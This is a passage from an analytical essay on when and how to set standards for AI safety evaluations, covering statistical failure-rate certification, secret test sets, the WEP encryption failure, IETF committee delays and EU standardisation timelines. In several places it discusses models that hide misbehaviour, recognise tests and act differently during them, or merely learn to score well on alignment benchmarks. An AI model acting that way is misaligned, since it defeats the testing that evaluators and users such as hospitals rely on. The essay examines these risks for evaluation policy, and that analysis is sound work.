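Some researchers think the statistical tools for certifying AI systems already exist. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should first decide how often a system may fail and in what range of conditions. A tester would then calculate an upper limit on the actual failure rate, without needing to look inside the system. Their proposal follows aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

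Their method takes an input, such as a photograph of a road, and makes many copies, each with small random changes. For each copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those numbers follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Repeating this for many inputs gives an average with a calculable margin of error. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1% of the exact figures and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

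The bell curve is attractive because it lets testers estimate the rate of failures they have never seen. Without an assumption like this, measuring rare failures takes a huge number of runs. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $3 million at $100 a run.

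This is a promising way to write a standard for a car's automatic brakes, but it transfers poorly to frontier models. The bell curve doesn't always hold, and Levy and Perl give the example of language models with typing errors in their prompts. More importantly, the method covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks. Random changes to a prompt are a reasonable stand-in for careless users' mistakes, but a criminal will look for the one prompt in a billion that works. The failures of a model that is hiding something would be even less random.

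Shared tools are a more modest and more convincing reason for optimism. Evaluators can already run the same tests on many models with free software such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. This removes many of the errors that arise when teams write their own testing code, and makes it easier for teams to repeat each other's work.

Testing models on data their developers can't see should help with leaks. On 27 July NIST announced a programme to do this with common measures and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers can contribute data and learn how leading models do on it, and developers can submit models. Dave and colleagues have tried to predict the side effects of secrecy with a simulated market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the questions private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks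 but moved them further apart on a few. This is only a hypothesis about real markets, since the result depends on how the researchers built the simulated one. Still, a secret test may reward the wrong abilities, and outsiders will find that harder to notice than with a public test.

### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' main objection is that nobody has a settled account of the hazard, at least for loss of control. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing and verification is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model trustworthy or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Companies' claims are also too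 vague to verify or disprove.

In her view, outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in inventive ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then try one another's methods, and other scientists could judge how good the investigators were. Her own team's report on Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code, so another team could not have repeated the analysis exactly.

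METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Better access would not have removed the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw everything, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

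Measurement may also be getting harder. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models do so well that the scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Evaluators then fall back on surveys, anecdotes and judgement, where two teams are most likely to differ.

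The sceptics are right about misaligned behaviour and largely right about automated research, but their argument is much weaker for hacking. Evaluators know what a break-in is, and most of their disagreements come from budgets, targets and small samples, which a written method can control. A standard could also help meet Cotra's demand for evidence that others can examine, by specifying what every report must contain.

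### How AI tests compare with cipher contests

Cryptographers agreed in advance on what an attacker could do. Evaluators could do the same for hacking by fixing the attacker's budget, tools and starting access. For misaligned behaviour, they would first have to agree on which acts count, and in which circumstances.

If an evaluator can publish the transcript of a successful hack, others can check it almost as easily as they can check a broken cipher. A claim that a model is safe is more like a claim that a cipher is secure, because someone may still break it. People came to trust AES because many rivals with full access to the design had tried and failed to break it. But frontier developers keep their models' internal workings secret, and only a few outside teams get to examine them closely.

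AI evaluators would like to learn about large models by testing small ones, as cryptographers learned about full ciphers by attacking weakened versions. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow. If they do, finding no problems in small models would be poor evidence about the next large one.

AES has also stayed the same since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks are evidence that it is secure. A developer may replace a frontier model within months, and much of the evidence about the old model then has to be gathered again for the new one. And a cipher works the same way in a contest as in a bank, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

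## Whether to fix AI standards now or wait

Evaluators are close to having a common test method for hacking ability, but tests of misaligned behaviour need much more work. People who accept both points still disagree about when to set standards. Some would standardise whatever is ready and revise it later. Others would wait until the tests have been shown to work, and a third group would let evaluators settle on common practices before any standards body gets involved.

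### The case for acting now

People who want to set standards now fear that separate practices will become hard to change. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) found the field so fragmented that firms don't know which rules and standards to follow. They cite databases of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American laws and regulations.

Switching to a common method also gets more expensive every year. Suppose an evaluator has tested ten models on its own 300 tasks. If it adopts a common set of 300 tasks, it has to retest those ten models or lose the comparison with new ones. At $1,000 per task per model, retesting costs $3 million, and developers may have withdrawn some models.

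The other fear is that legislators will rush out something worse after a disaster, as Congress did with the steamboat law of 1838. They would probably do better starting from a mediocre draft that experts have already argued over than from nothing.

The first fear is easy to exaggerate. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail three inches inwards along about 11,500 miles of track, nearly all of it in two days, so that their trains could run on northern lines. But they had put up with the mismatch for two decades after the Civil War, and they fixed it only once the lost traffic mattered enough.

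### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait fear lock-in and false assurance. Mueller and Yoo think committees can act faster than regulators, but they warn against standardising too early. A premature standard may go unused, or it may be widely adopted and give its users only an illusion of safety.

Technical assumptions can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power. People dispute how much less, but the bill's threshold, which California's current law also uses, would not have covered a model of that kind.

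False assurance is the more serious danger for safety tests. A hospital that knows nobody has tested a model for hidden misbehaviour will probably restrict what the model can do. If the hospital sees a certificate, it may lift those restrictions, even though the model could have behaved well because it recognised the test.

This position needs a stopping rule, though. Frontier models keep changing, so there will always be a respectable reason to wait another year.

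### The case for practice first

In the late 1970s ISO began planning Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for computer networks, before anyone had much experience of running large ones. Many governments backed OSI, but according to Mueller and Yoo it was far more complex than users needed, because its designers had to guess what people would want. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a rival group of engineers, preferred to approve methods that already worked on real networks, and the internet runs on its rules today.

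AI evaluators could work the same way, trying a method on real models and publishing the results. Other teams would repeat the work, and a standards body would later approve the methods whose results had been reproduced. The CVE list of software flaws took this route and had been in use for 12 years when an international body approved it.

The approach works well when failure is obvious. If a network rule is faulty, messages don't arrive and engineers fix it. But a faulty safety test looks like a good one until a model that passed it causes harm. Wi-Fi's first encryption method had this problem, because networks ran normally even though the encryption protected almost nothing.

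### WEP, a standard that outlived its security

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. WEP used an existing cipher, RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The sender mixes this stream with the message, and the receiver generates the same stream to undo the mixing. Two messages must never use the same stream, because an eavesdropper could then cancel it out and see how the messages differ, which is often enough to work out both.

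WEP was designed to prevent this by adding a different 24-bit number to the secret key for each packet, which carried the number unencrypted. But there are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and a busy network could use them all in about five hours. If devices chose them at random, a repeat became more likely than not after about 4,800 packets.

In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw. Some of the 24-bit numbers made the stream leak information about the secret key itself. An eavesdropper who collected several million packets could calculate the key, and free software soon did this automatically. Longer keys hardly helped, because the work needed to find a key grew only in proportion to its length.

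The IEEE finished a full replacement, which used AES, in June 2004. An industry group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, had already begun certifying devices against part of the unfinished draft in April 2003, under the name WPA. Because this stopgap still used RC4, though more carefully, many owners could install it as a software update, while the AES version usually required new hardware.

Many people kept using WEP. The Nintendo DS, a handheld games console released in 2004, could connect only to networks that used WEP or had no encryption, so some families left their home networks insecure in order to use it. In 2005 thieves broke into the systems of the American retailer TJX through a shop's poorly protected Wi-Fi and went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards. By August 2007 the breach had cost TJX roughly $250 million. The card industry let shops keep using WEP until the end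 of June 2010, almost nine years after Fluhrer and his colleagues published their attack.

WEP is good evidence for lock-in and false assurance, but weaker evidence that the IEEE moved too early. Cryptographers had known for decades that reusing a keystream was dangerous. The committee needed more cryptographers to review the design, and three more years of work by the same people might not have helped. A public contest like the one for AES would probably have exposed the reuse within months.

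The lock-in also came mostly from equipment. The IEEE replaced the text of the standard within three years of the attack, but it couldn't replace the consoles and cash registers already in use. AI evaluations run as software on rented computers, so evaluators can change their methods much more easily. A poor AI test is more likely to persist because a law or contract names it than because of equipment.

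### How commercial stakes slow a committee

One argument against waiting is that agreement may get harder as more money becomes involved. In *Standard Setting Committees*, the economist Timothy Simcoe (2010) tested this idea using data on 2,601 IETF proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was changing from a research network into a business.

Simcoe measured the share of organisations on each working group's mailing list that had addresses ending in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing fast and slow groups would have been misleading, because commercial groups may also have had harder technical problems. So he needed documents that dealt with the same problems but didn't involve the same conflicts.

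Besides standards, the IETF publishes informational and experimental papers, which go through the same procedure, often in the same working group. The IETF doesn't endorse these papers, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty caused the delays in standards, the papers should have slowed down just as much.

Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. For each extra percentage point of commercial participation, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. Simcoe's alternative estimates ranged from about 4 to 12 days per point. The effect was strongest for applications, where the technology was changing fastest.

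The comparison probably understates the effect, because authors could move a controversial proposal out of the standards track. When Simcoe corrected for this using the wording of first drafts, his estimate rose to 12.3 days but became less precise.

Standards that take longer may also be better. In Simcoe's mathematical model, some delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee argues. Delay becomes excessive when members profit from having their own design chosen and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. He did not measure whether the later standards were good enough to justify the extra months.

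For AI, his results favour starting early on subjects where no company yet has an advantage to defend, such as the contents of an incident report. They also suggest that companies will be slow to agree on a common release threshold, whenever the work begins. Internet companies had to agree eventually because incompatible equipment is of little use, but AI companies can sell their models without agreeing on a test.

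### Six years, or four

Harmonised standards in the EU take much longer than internet standards did. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that the process took six years on average, including three for drafting and reaching consensus. *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) points out that this period runs from the Commission's request to the listing in the Official Journal, so the drafters are responsible for only part of it. It reports that the last step, from publication to listing, took 1.2 years. Even if drafting took no time, companies would still wait about three years for the legal benefit.

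The delays are partly due to the standards' legal force. Ashton (2026) notes in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that court rulings worsened the delays by raising the status of harmonised standards in EU law.

If a standard published today had taken six years to develop, work on it would have started in December 2020. GPT-3 was then the best-known language model, ChatGPT was almost two years away, and the European Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act. When ChatGPT appeared, EU legislators had to overhaul a draft law built around single-purpose systems. A committee working from a 2020 request would have had the same problem, and nobody would have asked it to consider AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

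In October 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules that it estimates would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main measures, including clearer deadlines, wider use of specifications from outside the official system, and interim documents that companies could use to help show conformity until the standard is finished. Other standards bodies could help with urgent or specialised work. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

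Saving two years is worthwhile, but work on a four-year standard published today would still have begun in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch. If developers replace their leading models every six months, a four-year project spans eight generations of models. That is acceptable for definitions and reporting rules, which change slowly, but far too long for a set of hacking tasks.

Setting standards faster also has drawbacks. Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants shorter votes and no separate periods for translation, but Mueller and Yoo warn that short comment periods shut out people without the staff to respond quickly. Three small-business groups raise a similar concern in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the Commission's aims but asks for stronger representation.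 Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source developers to benefit significantly from the revision, and lists poor adaptation to fast-moving software among the faults of the current rules.

### How long earlier fields took

The table gives rough lags for the fields whose histories are relevant to AI. "Accepted" means that much of the field used the standard, whether or not a standards body had approved it.

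| Field | Wide use from about | First accepted standard | Lag in years | Binding force | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1820 | 1852, federal pressure test | 32 | 1852, the same law | 32 |
| Factory boilers, US | 1850 | 1889, manufacturers' specifications | 39 | 1908, Massachusetts rules | 58 |
| Software in medical devices | 1980 | 2001, AAMI's process standard | 21 | still optional in the US | 46 so far |
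| Security of online software | 1995 | 1999, CVE names for flaws | 4 | 2026, EU duty to report exploited flaws | 31 |
| Commercial encryption | 1972 | 1977, DES | 5 | 1977, for US agencies, with waivers | 5 |

The first accepted standard took 4 to 39 years to emerge, and it took 5 to 58 years for a standard to become binding. Encryption got a standard quickly partly because the US government wanted to buy encryption and asked for a standard while the market was still small. Standard names for software flaws also caught on quickly, because they required little of the scanner companies.

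These figures are approximate. Nobody can say in which year factory boilers came into wide use, and the choice of milestone matters even more. In software security, card companies began requiring shops by contract to follow common rules in 2004. Counting those rules as binding would cut the lag from 31 years to 9.

The choice of fields also biases the result toward shorter lags, because the table includes only fields that eventually produced standards worth studying. The fields aren't independent either, since the medical software committee borrowed its framework from general software engineering.

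Even if the five fields in the table were a fair sample, they would be a poor guide to AI. If AI were a sixth field drawn at random from the same population, its lag would be equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the six. There would therefore be a one in three chance that its lag was shorter or longer than all five in the table.

### Ways to make standards easier to revise

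Much of the dispute about timing would disappear if a bad standard were easy to replace. The simplest design puts the stable parts in the main text and the rest in a replaceable annex. For a hacking test, the main text would list what evaluators must report, and the annex would contain the task specifications and budgets.

This has worked well on the internet. TLS, the method that secures web pages, also used RC4, but only as one entry on a list of ciphers. The IETF banned RC4 in 2015 because it had become too weak, and browsers and websites used another cipher from the list. Simcoe (2013) argues more generally that the internet's division into separate parts makes it easy to adapt. But a list can also preserve bad options. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could push some websites into using weak ciphers left over from the 1990s. An AI developer with a choice of annexes would likewise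 be tempted to pick the easiest, so a new annex should replace the old one after a short overlap.

Somebody must also be able to change the annex quickly. ISO does this with its country codes, which a maintenance agency updates without waiting for a new edition of the standard. When Swaziland became Eswatini in 2018, the agency changed the entry. Hacking tasks are far more contentious than country names, so an agency for AI tests would need to be independent of the developers.

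An expiry date forces a committee to review its work. At ISO's default lengths, the four formal rounds take 38 weeks, so a committee would have to start replacing a two-year standard within about 15 months of publishing it, even if drafting took no time. A company that dislikes the standard could stall the replacement until the old text lapses. A law could guard against this by keeping the reporting duties in force after the test expires.

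Ashton reports that a June 2026 deal between EU legislators on product laws lets the Commission write common specifications without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort, and the power ends after 48 months.

NIST's zero drafts are meant to save time at the start of the standards process, and a standards body can still change them. The project began in March 2025. By 30 July 2026, NIST had produced a full public draft on documenting models and datasets, with comments open until 16 September, but the draft on testing and evaluation was still an outline.

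That is rather slow for a project meant to speed things up, although collecting outside comments takes time and NIST also wants to broaden participation. The testing draft will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific methods, so it won't make two laboratories' hacking scores comparable. A good first draft also can't remove the commercial conflicts that Simcoe measured, but it may at least reveal them before a committee starts its work.

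Interim specifications are the best way to meet an urgent need. WPA, for example, protected many Wi-Fi users more than a year before the full standard was ready. But interim specifications tend to linger, and the IEEE did not formally discourage WPA's encryption method until 2012.

Even an interim standard would overstate what tests of misaligned behaviour can show. The IETF's experimental papers are a better model. Simcoe describes a case in which the IETF published a method for managing network congestion as an experiment, without endorsing it. The ideas were later published as a proposed standard. Evaluators could publish a common test for misaligned behaviour on the same terms. Other teams could then run it and look for faults, but no developer could cite a pass as proof that its model was safe.
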